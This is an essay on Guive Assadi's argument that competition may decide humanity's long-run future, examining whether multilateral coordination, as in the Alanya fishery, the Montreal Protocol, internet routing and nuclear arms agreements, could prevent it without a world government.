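# Whether technology can make multilateral coordination possible without a world government, and what prevents it in practice

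## How competition could decide the future, and how agreement might prevent it

Multilateral coordination means that independent actors, with no authority above them, jointly prevent actions that would give each of them a competitive edge but that the group does not want. States do this when they agree to limit a weapon or a pollutant, as do herders when they ration a shared pasture. It matters for the long-run future because competition can lead a whole society to an outcome that hardly any of its members wanted. A world government could prevent this, but none exists, and one would bring its own dangers.

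In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for the outcome to avoid, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as chosen if it lay within the dominant actors' initial bargaining range, meaning the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections or a regulated market, does not make a future evolutionary either. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi adds that the test is what people living before the change would have chosen. Competition may also alter preferences, so the inhabitants of an evolutionary future will probably find it reasonable. It might even be good, but it would still be evolutionary if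 no one had the power to choose beforehand.

### The spread of farming

Assadi's historical example is how farming replaced foraging. Farming feeds more people from the same land, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. A band could refuse to farm, but it could not stop its neighbours from farming, and Stone Age people had no way to reach an agreement across a continent.

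Recent genetic work supports the displacement part of this story, at least for Europe. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) simulated farmers moving into a continent of foragers. The simulation reproduced both the speed of the advance, about a kilometre a year, and the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans only when fewer than 0.1% of farmers converted a forager to farming each year. Farming therefore spread across Europe mostly through the migration of farmers. The basic model starts the foragers at a twentieth of the farmers' population density, but that figure is an input from earlier literature, so the model doesn't independently show that numbers decided the outcome. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) found more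 mixing between the two populations after the farmers' first advance, so the foragers did not simply vanish. DNA shows who left descendants, but not how much of the displacement was violent.

The claim about health needs more qualification. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found falling adult height in 14 analyses of populations across several continents. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the decline to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine and the infections that come with settled life. But height held steady or rose in some regions, and Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, describe stunted growth among the earliest farmers as common but regionally variable. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet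 and population dynamics* points to a growing body of research in which foragers and farmers differed less than the classic studies suggested. Disease from animals also seems to have come later. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, screened DNA from 1,313 ancient people and detected animal-borne pathogens only from about 6,500 years ago, with a peak about 5,000 years ago. Farming began thousands of years earlier, so these diseases probably affected later herders more than the first farmers.

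*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* sets out Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel's theory of how farming could spread even if it made people shorter and sicker. Cereals and settled living first raised fertility, and populations grew by 1% to 2% a year, doubling every 35 to 70 years. Then infant deaths, new pathogens and poor nutrition raised mortality until growth stopped. By that time there were many more farmers, whatever their lives were like. The mechanism is therefore fairly well supported. The claim that most people would have refused farming is less certain, and Assadi concedes in the interview that nobody left a written account of not wanting to become a farmer.

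### Two hypothetical cases

Assadi applies the same mechanism to two speculative futures. In one, digital minds do most of the work and make most of the decisions. Their owners, or the minds themselves, can copy and edit them quickly, so the versions that work hardest multiply and traits that give no competitive advantage disappear. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, conscious experience disappears too. Bostrom had examined this kind of competition earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). The other future is the settlement of space, which the economist Robin Hanson modelled in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) as a wave of colonists in which whoever reaches a star first keeps it. Colonies that spend resources on anything besides the next launch fall behind, until the frontier consists of those who care mainly about staying on it. Growth at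 the frontier is enormous but very wasteful, since on average only one of the ships a frontier colony sends out survives to found another colony.

### The collective action problem

These cases are all collective action problems, in which each actor gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. In the smallest version, two states, A and B, would both prefer a world without some practice, such as a new weapon or a way of redesigning minds for work. Each can restrain itself or cheat. Higher numbers are better.

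| | B restrains | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If state B restrains itself, state A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by restraint. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by restraint. A does better by cheating in either case, and B reasons the same way, so both cheat and get 1 when they could each have had 3. This can happen without either state being malicious or confused. Only the order of the numbers matters for the result. A forager band that declined to farm among farming neighbours was roughly in the position of the state that gets 0.

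The temptation to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without showing any oneself, grows in larger groups because each member contributes a smaller share of the total. In the interview, Assadi and the host discuss a pasture that a hundred herders share equally. One herder who doubles his grazing adds 1% to the total load. He keeps the whole benefit in fatter cattle, while everyone shares the loss of grass. If all hundred do the same, there may be no grass left.

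The table describes a single encounter with no penalties. Repeated encounters, inspections, or a deposit that cheaters forfeit would change the numbers, and most proposals for coordination amount to ways of changing them.

### Three conditions that could stop the pressure

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which might let people choose their future. Assadi draws on Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

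A world government is the most familiar option. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the human community that successfully claims the "monopoly of legitimate physical violence within a particular territory". Assadi's definition of a world government extends that monopoly to all of human civilisation, including any part that has left Earth. Such a government could ban an advantageous practice everywhere at once, which would remove the payoff of 5 from the table. It could also allot property in space and take it back from settlers who broke the rules. But it might make bad decisions or collapse, and even a government that lasted a million years would rule for only a small part of the time Earth can support life.

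Strong multilateral coordination would also keep competition from deciding the future, but without giving a world government a monopoly on power. The parties would agree on which practices to forgo and police the agreement themselves.

A strong defensive advantage, where defence is so much easier than attack that an actor can safely ignore its competitors, would remove the need for either a world government or multilateral coordination. Assadi cites the precedent of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where foragers kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. It is unclear whether future technology will give every state similar protection. In space, a defender might see an attacker coming from far away, but a fairly small projectile at high speed could wreck a planet. The expansion of the universe will eventually make groups of galaxies safe from one another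 by putting them permanently out of reach, but not for tens of billions of years.

This third condition has a gap, because easy defence protects what an actor already holds but not its share of what nobody holds yet. Assadi acknowledges in the interview that if every star went permanently to whoever grabbed it first, without violence, competition could still favour those most obsessed with grabbing. Easy defence would then stop competition from deciding the future only if obsession gave little advantage, or if the claiming was already over.

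### A lower bound, and how far to trust it

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, its probability cannot be lower than the probability that all three are missing. Assadi writes this as a product. With G for world government, C for strong multilateral coordination and D for strong defensive advantage:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C, given no G) × P(no D, given no G and no C)

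Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that no world government will arise, an 80% chance that strong coordination will fail in that case, and a 75% chance that there will then be no strong defensive advantage. The lower bound is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.42. These numbers are illustrative, and Assadi does not advocate any particular estimate. They are meant to show what a confident optimist has to believe. If the first two figures stay the same, getting the bound below 5% requires being about 91% sure of a strong defensive advantage. The figure is a lower bound because a world government or a coalition could exist and still fail to use its power. It also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its machines; a 10% chance that it does not would reduce 0.42 to about 0.38.

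The weak point in Assadi's argument is the word "inevitable". The bound of 0.42 assumes that competition is certain to decide the future when all three conditions are absent. If the probability is instead *q*, the bound is *q* × 0.42, which is 0.21 when *q* is one half.

There are decent reasons to set it lower than 1. Many disadvantageous practices survive today without a world government to protect them. Assadi's example is civilian nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer and burning fossil fuels leads to lost working hours and medical expenses. Many people have few children or none. Constitutions and religions still reflect decisions people made centuries ago. The present is imperfect evidence because nuclear deterrence already shields some states from conquest, but deterrence hardly explains why an expensive energy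 policy survives economic competition.

Assadi replies that wealth and rapid change may only have suspended selection. Incomes stand far above subsistence because economies have grown faster than populations, and rich societies can keep habits that would ruin poor ones. Robin Hanson calls this interval the "dreamtime". If people can extract only so much wealth from fixed resources, growth must eventually stop, and a rising population could then bring incomes back down. Also, a practice that is advantageous at one level of technology may not have time to displace its rivals before the technology changes, but it will have time once invention slows.

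This reply shows that the survival of costly practices over two centuries is poor evidence about the next ten thousand years. It does not get *q* to 1, because it depends on forecasts that growth must slow and that population will keep rising. The growth forecast seems stronger. In the interview, Assadi recommends a paper that disputes the population forecast for humans, and falls back on the ease of copying digital minds. If the dreamtime is real, actors also have the slack to negotiate while it lasts.

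Another objection accepts that selection will return but denies that it must change what people value. Carl Shulman, on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), imagined two neighbouring civilisations expanding into empty space. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Locusts' advantage is small, because the Eudaimonians can expand at full speed first and turn to happy lives once they are safe. Assadi classes this as a case of defensive advantage, since it requires a time when rivals can no longer take anything away. It also requires values that hold steady throughout the race, whereas Hanson assumes colonists with values diverse or changeable enough for selection to work on. Hanson also assumes short hops between stars, which give selection many generations to act. *Space races* notes that long-range settlement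 would involve few generations, so competition inside a civilisation might lead to different strategies. These points don't make an evolutionary future unlikely, but they do mean that 0.42, or whatever figure a reader prefers, is the chance that competition goes unchecked, and that a further argument is needed to show that unchecked competition leads to a world nobody wanted.

### What the case for agreement claims

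In Hanson (2008), the character of future settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A world state is one solution to a global collective action problem, but the political economist Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared resources and the treaty that protects the ozone layer both suggest that it is not the only one. People have usually assumed that strong coordination requires a state. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" popularized the example of a shared pasture, thought that only a government could prevent overgrazing, either by managing the pasture or by enforcing private property in it. Assadi warns that a world government could become a global tyranny, perhaps a very stable one with no outside world to compare it with, and says that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising.

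Technology might remove obstacles to agreement between actors who still want different things, or it might make what they want more alike.

Two obstacles can prevent agreement even between perfectly rational actors. The first is private information, which is what one party knows about its own strength, intentions or wishes and others cannot check. It may keep the parties from finding a deal that all of them would prefer to no deal. The second is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot assure others that it will keep an agreement once it would benefit from breaking it. The table shows this problem. Even if A and B both sincerely promise restraint, each would still get 5 instead of 3 by breaking its promise while the other kept to it. Better inspection might help with private information, and security deposits or machines that carry out an agreement automatically might help with commitment.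 Assadi makes only a modest claim for such devices, because technology may equally improve deception.

More similar goals would change the payoffs directly. Suppose each state valued the other's gains as much as its own. Joint restraint would then be worth 3 + 3 = 6 to A, and cheating a restrained partner would be worth only 5 + 0 = 5, so A would no longer be tempted to cheat. Partial sympathy can be enough. If A gives B's payoff a weight *w*, A prefers restraint towards a restrained partner when 3 + 3*w* exceeds 5, or when *w* is greater than two-thirds.

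## Three cases of coordination without a central authority

Assadi gives three examples of independent actors coordinating without a government to direct them: a fishery at Alanya in Turkey, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and the protocol that networks use to exchange routes across the internet. Assadi describes each in only a few sentences, but the details matter because the participants faced very different temptations to cheat, and the state was more involved at Alanya than the summary suggests.

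### The fishery at Alanya

About 100 people worked Alanya's inshore fishery, mostly from boats with a crew of two or three. Ostrom (1990), drawing on fieldwork by the ecologist Fikret Berkes, reports that in the early 1970s fishers quarrelled over the best spots, sometimes violently, and that the competition raised their costs and left each boat unsure what it would catch. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file from Arizona State University, some set their nets so close to a neighbour's that they cut off his fish. Members of the local cooperative began experimenting with ways to share the spots, and settled the rules after more than a decade of trial and error.

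Each September the fishers listed the usable sites by name, spaced so that a net at one would not intercept fish bound for the next. Every licensed fisher could enter a draw for a starting site, whether or not he belonged to the cooperative. From September to January each boat moved one site east every day. The fish reversed their migration in January, so the boats then moved one site west every day until May. This gave everyone the same chance at the best sites. In 1983 there were 37 boats for 34 sites, so some fishers drew no site and mended nets or fished with longlines until the rotation gave them one.

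Assadi describes the scheme as a cap on fishing licences, meant to prevent overfishing. More detailed accounts don't support the claim that there was a cap, since every licensed fisher could take part and there was no general limit on who could fish. The rules limited how many nets were in good water on a given day, but not the size of the catch. Some fishers have since said that the system ended overfishing, but they were speaking from memory, not from measurements of the stock. Alanya is better evidence that fishers can stop fighting over space than that they can conserve fish.

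Rotation made cheating easy to detect. A fisher assigned to a productive site would almost certainly be there early in the morning, so he would find anyone who had taken his place. He was willing to defend the spot, by force if necessary, and the others supported him because they wanted their own turns at good sites respected. As a result, nobody had to pay for patrols. Ostrom reports only a few infractions, which the fishers dealt with at the local coffeehouse.

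Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, worked out when a lottery of this kind enforces itself. Take two fishers and two sites, one worth 14 over a year and the other worth 6. If both crowd on to the better site, they get 7 each. The fisher who drew the worse site is tempted to abandon it, since 7 is more than 6, even though the two of them would earn 20 in total by keeping to the draw and only 14 by crowding. Now suppose that the rightful user catches an intruder with probability *p* and sends him back to port with nothing. Intruding is then worth (1 − *p*) × 7 on average, and it stops paying once *p* exceeds one-seventh, or about 14%. In general, if honest fishing is worth *H* and undetected cheating is worth a larger amount *G*, honesty pays when

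*p* > 1 − *H*/*G*

At Alanya *p* was close to 1. When sites are of similar value, the lottery needs no policing. For example, if two sites are worth 8 and 6, and both fishers crowd onto the better one, each gets 4. The fisher with the worse site therefore does best to stay there and get 6.

Rotation also made cheating less tempting, because everyone eventually got a turn at the best site and a fisher who stayed there for a week would wrong seven colleagues instead of one. Berkes, whom Kaivanto quotes, noted that the community dealt with intruders "sometimes with the threat of violence".

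The fishers did this daily policing themselves, as Assadi says, but they had help getting started. Çelik and Sağbaş (2020), in *Ortak Malların Yönetilmesi ve Ortakların Trajedisi*, report that in the 1960s Alanya's leading citizens had taken the best grounds for themselves. The other fishers founded the cooperative in 1969, and the leading citizens refused to join because its rules would end their control of those grounds. The founders then went to the district gendarmerie and, with the law behind them, made the holdouts join and obey. The fishers continued to file their signed list every year with the mayor and the gendarmes, and national legislation gave cooperatives some authority over "local arrangements". The state seldom had to act once the system was running, but by then it had helped force the most powerful opponents to comply.

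The lottery no longer runs. Çelik and Sağbaş interviewed fishers in the town and found that interest in fishing had declined since the early 2000s, which removed the need for a draw. About 50 people still fished, and the cooperative survived. Its president told them that everyone had absorbed the system and the old quarrels had not come back. Kaivanto writes that tourism had completely displaced fishing by 2005, but the interviews are more direct evidence. In both accounts, the rotation ended because fewer people wanted the sites, and there is no sign that cheating ended it.

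Inshore communities in Newfoundland also drew lots for cod-trap sites until 1992, when the Canadian government closed the fishery because the cod had collapsed. Much of the damage came from offshore trawlers, which the local draws did not cover. Some groups never reach an agreement. Fishers at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, also in Turkey, failed to establish effective rules, and both grounds became badly overcrowded.

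### Ostrom's design principles

To explain why some groups coordinate without a central authority when others don't, Ostrom began with a variant of Hardin's pasture in which the herders write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. Each herder can refuse terms that look unfair or too expensive, so nobody has to accept a deal worse than no deal. The herders know the pasture and watch one another anyway, whereas a distant official would have to hire inspectors and might punish the wrong people. The contract can still fail if the herders misjudge how much grazing the grass can bear, or if the enforcer does not do the job.

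Ostrom then used real cases to derive eight design principles that seemed to characterise long-lasting commons. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, gathered 91 studies relevant to the principles and coded 77 individual cases. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven conditions. A case supports a condition if the condition was present and the commons did well, or if it was absent and the commons failed. The last column gives the number of supporting cases for each contrary case.

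| Principle | Condition | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | It is clear who may use the resource | 5.3 |
| | It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 2.2 |
| Fit | Rules on time, place, equipment or quantity suit local conditions | 5.0 |
| | Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 10.0 |
| Collective choice | Most people under the rules can help change them | 2.8 |
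| Monitoring | Someone actively checks the resource and its users | 3.8 |
| | The monitors are users, or answer to them | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the offence | 2.3 |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 3.2 |
| Right to organise | Outside governments do not challenge the users' rules | 2.2 |
| Nesting | Several layers of organisation share the work | 2.0 |

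The strongest result was for having monitors who are users or answer to users, an arrangement much like Alanya's. The weakest was for nesting, which narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

These are correlations among published case studies, which are not a random sample of the world's commons, and causation may run in the opposite direction. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India in which guarded forests were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is already in poor condition. Critics also object that the principles are too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, for instance, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go, so sharp boundaries would not suit them.

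*Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) recoded 69 of the cases with a stricter definition of success, which ruled out conflict and mistrust as well as ecological decline. Successful cases met 8.7 of the eleven conditions on average, and failures met 4.3. Every case that met ten or more succeeded. Individual conditions were poor predictors of the outcome, so the conditions probably work in combination. But only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information, and some of the correlation comes from the definition of success, because a commons with unresolved conflict counts as a failure and a means of resolving conflict is one of the conditions.

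States already have the right to organise agreements among themselves, because no government above them can interfere. But this also means no higher authority can make a powerful holdout cooperate, as the gendarmes did at Alanya.

### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty is a better test because its members are sovereign states. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. This frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. At first it required them only to halve CFC production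 and use by the end of the century, but amendments required rich countries to phase out CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

Some features of the problem made agreement unusually easy. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. These companies could also expect to sell the substitutes. The United States even had reason to act alone. In the late 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that even if no other country controlled the gases, doing so would cost the United States around $20 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. In the earlier example of two rival states, by contrast, a state that restrained itself while its rival cheated got nothing.

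Poorer countries had less reason to join, since they had released few CFCs and wanted cheap refrigeration. China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The fund has since spent several billion dollars, and donors and recipients have equal representation on the committee that runs it. The protocol also restricts members' trade with non-members in CFCs and some products containing them. Once the main producers and buyers had joined, a country that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers, which made free-riding less attractive.

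The 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty bans. It projected that, if current policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

### Unreported CFC-11

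The treaty relies on governments to report their own production, and for several years their reports omitted a substantial violation involving CFC-11, a gas used to create the bubbles in foam insulation. Reported production had fallen almost to zero, so the gas's concentration in the atmosphere should have kept falling steadily, even with old foam and refrigerators still leaking it.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The measurements came from a network of remote stations that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration runs to track the background composition of the air. The paper calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter.

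CFC-11 levels can fall more slowly without anyone cheating. Changes in atmospheric circulation can alter how fast the gas breaks down, and demolishing old buildings releases it from their insulation. Montzka and colleagues tested the first explanation with models and found that it could account for only part of the change. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. Leakage from old products could explain this only if it had sped up implausibly fast. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 also carried other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone there was probably making the gas again, but measurements from the remote stations were not enough to identify a country.

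In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues used measurements from two stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Concentrations there jump when the wind brings polluted air from industrial regions. The researchers used weather models to trace these jumps back and estimate how much gas each region had released. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The origin of the rest remained uncertain because much of the world had no station near enough for a similar estimate.

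Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation with investigators on the ground, reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal production. In 2021, Montzka and colleagues found that global CFC-11 emissions had dropped by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, and Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

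This detection was impressive, and it didn't require anyone to enter a factory. But the first published warning came more than five years after the extra emissions began, and tracing them to eastern China depended on two stations that happened to be downwind. The other parties imposed no trade penalty on China. The cheats were private firms trying to save money, and their government had the power to stop them and little reason to protect them. The outcome might have been quite different if the Chinese state itself had badly wanted the gas.

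### Internet routing

The internet is made up of more than 70,000 separately run networks, which belong to telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and others. No central office plans the paths that data take between them. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. A neighbour that accepts the announcement adds its own number to the path and passes the route on, until networks on the other side of the world have a path back to the first network. A network that receives several routes to the same addresses chooses between them by its own rules, which often favour routes through paying customers and then shorter paths. The operators set payments between them by contract.

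Using BGP is in each operator's interest because a network that insisted on its own protocol could not exchange traffic with the rest, so nobody needs to punish operators for leaving. Drivers keep to the same side of the road for much the same reason. BGP is a weak example of the multilateral coordination that would be needed to prevent an evolutionary future, because an operator gains almost nothing by abandoning it.

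The harder problem is getting operators to announce only true routes. BGP was designed for operators who trusted one another, and by itself it has no way to check that a network has the right to announce a block of addresses. In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered local providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a false route to some of YouTube's addresses, and its international carrier passed the route on. Routers use the route announced for the smallest, most specific block, so the false route drew much of the world's YouTube traffic to Pakistan, where it stopped. YouTube's engineers then announced more specific routes of their own, and the carrier withdrew the false route after about two hours.

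That was apparently an accident, but others have done it deliberately. In April 2018 attackers announced addresses belonging to Amazon's domain-name service, used them to send a cryptocurrency site's visitors to a fake copy of the site, and stole about $150,000.

The main remedy is a cryptographic record of which network may announce which addresses. The five regional registries that hand out internet addresses certify these records, and other networks can automatically reject an announcement that conflicts with one. Operators have a mixed incentive to take part, because publishing records protects their addresses only to the extent that other networks check them, and those that check bear the expense while much of the benefit goes to others. Adoption has been slow. Engineers published the core standards in 2012, but records did not cover half of the routes for the older and more common type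 of address until May 2024, according to monitoring by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. By then most of the largest carriers were rejecting routes that failed the check, which limited how far a false route could spread.

The check covers only the network at the origin of a route, so an attacker can still pretend to be a stop on the way to the true owner. A later standard, BGPsec, has each network sign its part of the path, but hardly anyone has deployed it, partly because it gives little protection until most networks on a path take part. The registries' records are also a new target for attackers. In January 2024 someone broke into the registry account of Orange's Spanish network and altered its records. Other networks then rejected genuine routes, and many customers lost their connections for several hours.

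### Would the same methods restrain a powerful technology?

The three cases differ in ways that affect how well their lessons apply to technologies such as the rapid copying and editing of digital minds, or a weapon that gives its owner a decisive lead.

| | Alanya | Montreal Protocol | Internet routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | About 100 fishers | Nearly 200 states, but few producers | More than 70,000 networks |
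| Gain from cheating | A better day's catch | Cheaper materials | Usually none, sometimes stolen money or data |
| Time to notice | The same morning | More than five years for CFC-11 | Often minutes or hours |
| State in the background | Gendarmes and national law | None above the parties, but each polices its own firms | Courts, contracts and criminal law |
| Closeness of interests | All wanted a fair turn and fewer fights | All gained from ozone, with unequal costs | All wanted to be connected |

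The number of actors seems to be a poor guide to whether coordination will succeed, since the largest group had the least trouble getting everyone to take part. These cases differ from the ones that worry Assadi in how little anyone could gain by cheating. Kaivanto's condition shows roughly how much this matters. When undetected cheating was worth 7 and honesty 6, a 14% chance of getting caught was enough to keep a fisher honest. If cheating were worth a hundred times as much as honesty, the chance would have to exceed 99%.

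Even that figure assumes that the others can deny a cheat any gain once they catch it. A fisher who took the best site for a day was no stronger the next morning, and a firm that made illegal foam could not defy the Chinese police. But some technologies might make a cheat too powerful to punish. Assadi discusses the possibility that a burst of economic growth in only one country could enable it to conquer the rest. If breaking an agreement on a new technology set off such a burst, catching the cheat after five years might be useless.

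Editing a digital mind on a private computer could also be harder to detect than releasing CFC-11. The gas mixes into the air and stays there for decades, so a station thousands of kilometres away can pick it up, while the edit would leave no comparable trace.

Advanced technology may favour agreement when only a few companies or states can build it, because the parties have fewer producers to watch, as they did with CFCs. Parties can also change the payoffs, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. Substitutes made it cheaper to give up CFCs, the fund covered much of the remaining cost for poorer countries, and the trade rules made it costly to stay outside. A group trying to restrain a dangerous technology could look for a safer one that provides most of the same benefits. That would help less if the parties wanted an advantage over each other, because they would all have access to the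 substitute.

The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can coordinate globally for decades without a world government. But Assadi chose these examples because they worked, so they don't indicate how often coordination succeeds. None of them required a powerful state to give up something it regarded as vital to its security. Attempts to limit weapons come closer to requiring this.

Ostrom was also cautious about applying lessons from villages to the whole world. In *Challenge of Common Pool Resources* (2008), she wrote that effective governance had proved more difficult globally than locally, and she criticised officials and analysts who prescribed a single ideal solution for every resource. The Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* notes that many of her ideas came from small, tight-knit communities, and that it remains an open question how far they can guide the use of waters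 that no state owns.

*Revisiting the Commons* counts resources that depend on international cooperation among the most difficult to manage. More participants and greater cultural differences make rules harder to agree on and enforce. States can usually refuse a treaty they dislike, so a few holdouts can weaken it for everyone. Rapid change leaves less time to learn, and there is only one planet to experiment on. Alanya's fishers spent more than ten years adjusting their rules, and a bad season meant a smaller catch. If a technology could give the first party to cheat a permanent lead, the parties might have no chance to correct their rules.

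## Attempts to restrain weapons, biology and AI

Agreements about weapons are a harder test of multilateral coordination than the arrangement among the fishers of Alanya, who risked a day's catch by trusting one another. A state that gives up a powerful weapon may risk conquest if its rivals keep theirs. Governments have been attempting such agreements since the first atomic bombs.

### The Baruch Plan

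In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had fewer than ten. A committee led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public official David Lilienthal considered how to stop a nuclear arms race, and concluded that a ban policed by inspectors would fail. The same mines and plants could supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what the owners intended. The committee proposed instead that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any country that mined uranium for itself would be breaking the rules whatever its purpose, which would make cheating much easier to recognise. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized those on its own soil would not get far ahead of the rest.

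President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the new system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and each government would punish violations under its own laws. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

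Each order left one side exposed. Under the American version, the Soviet Union would open its territory and hand over its mines while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet version, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The payoffs from the earlier two-state example give a rough idea of how much trust the side that goes first would need. No deal was worth 1 to each state, joint restraint was worth 3, and restraint in the face of a cheating rival was worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side follows through, going first pays when 3*p* exceeds 1, or when *p* is greater than one-third. But facing an armed rival without weapons could be much worse than 0. If it were worth −10, going first would pay only when

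3*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 1

which requires *p* to exceed 11/13, or about 85%. Neither government had anything like that much confidence in the other.

In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The commitment problem and Soviet hostility to foreign inspectors both damaged the negotiations, but solving either might not have saved them. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that he would have wanted his own whatever the Americans did. If Holloway is right, there may have been no bargaining range, because the Soviet leadership preferred an arms race to any deal that left it without the bomb.

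### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required much less of the strongest states. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, these members gain access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology in power, medicine and farming, and sends inspectors to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

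Governments declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare the records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to keep watch between visits. The inspectors aim to notice quickly if enough material for one bomb goes missing. The agency takes that amount to be 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

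Auditing declared material does not reveal a secret plant. Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium while inspectors visited its declared sites, and outsiders learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In response, governments drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which allows inspectors to visit undeclared places and test for traces of nuclear work. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have accepted it.

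When inspectors have found a country violating its nuclear obligations, the consequences have depended on which powerful states objected and what they were prepared to do. In 1992, samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone itself, and any permanent member of the council can veto a penalty. The discovery made little difference, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later.

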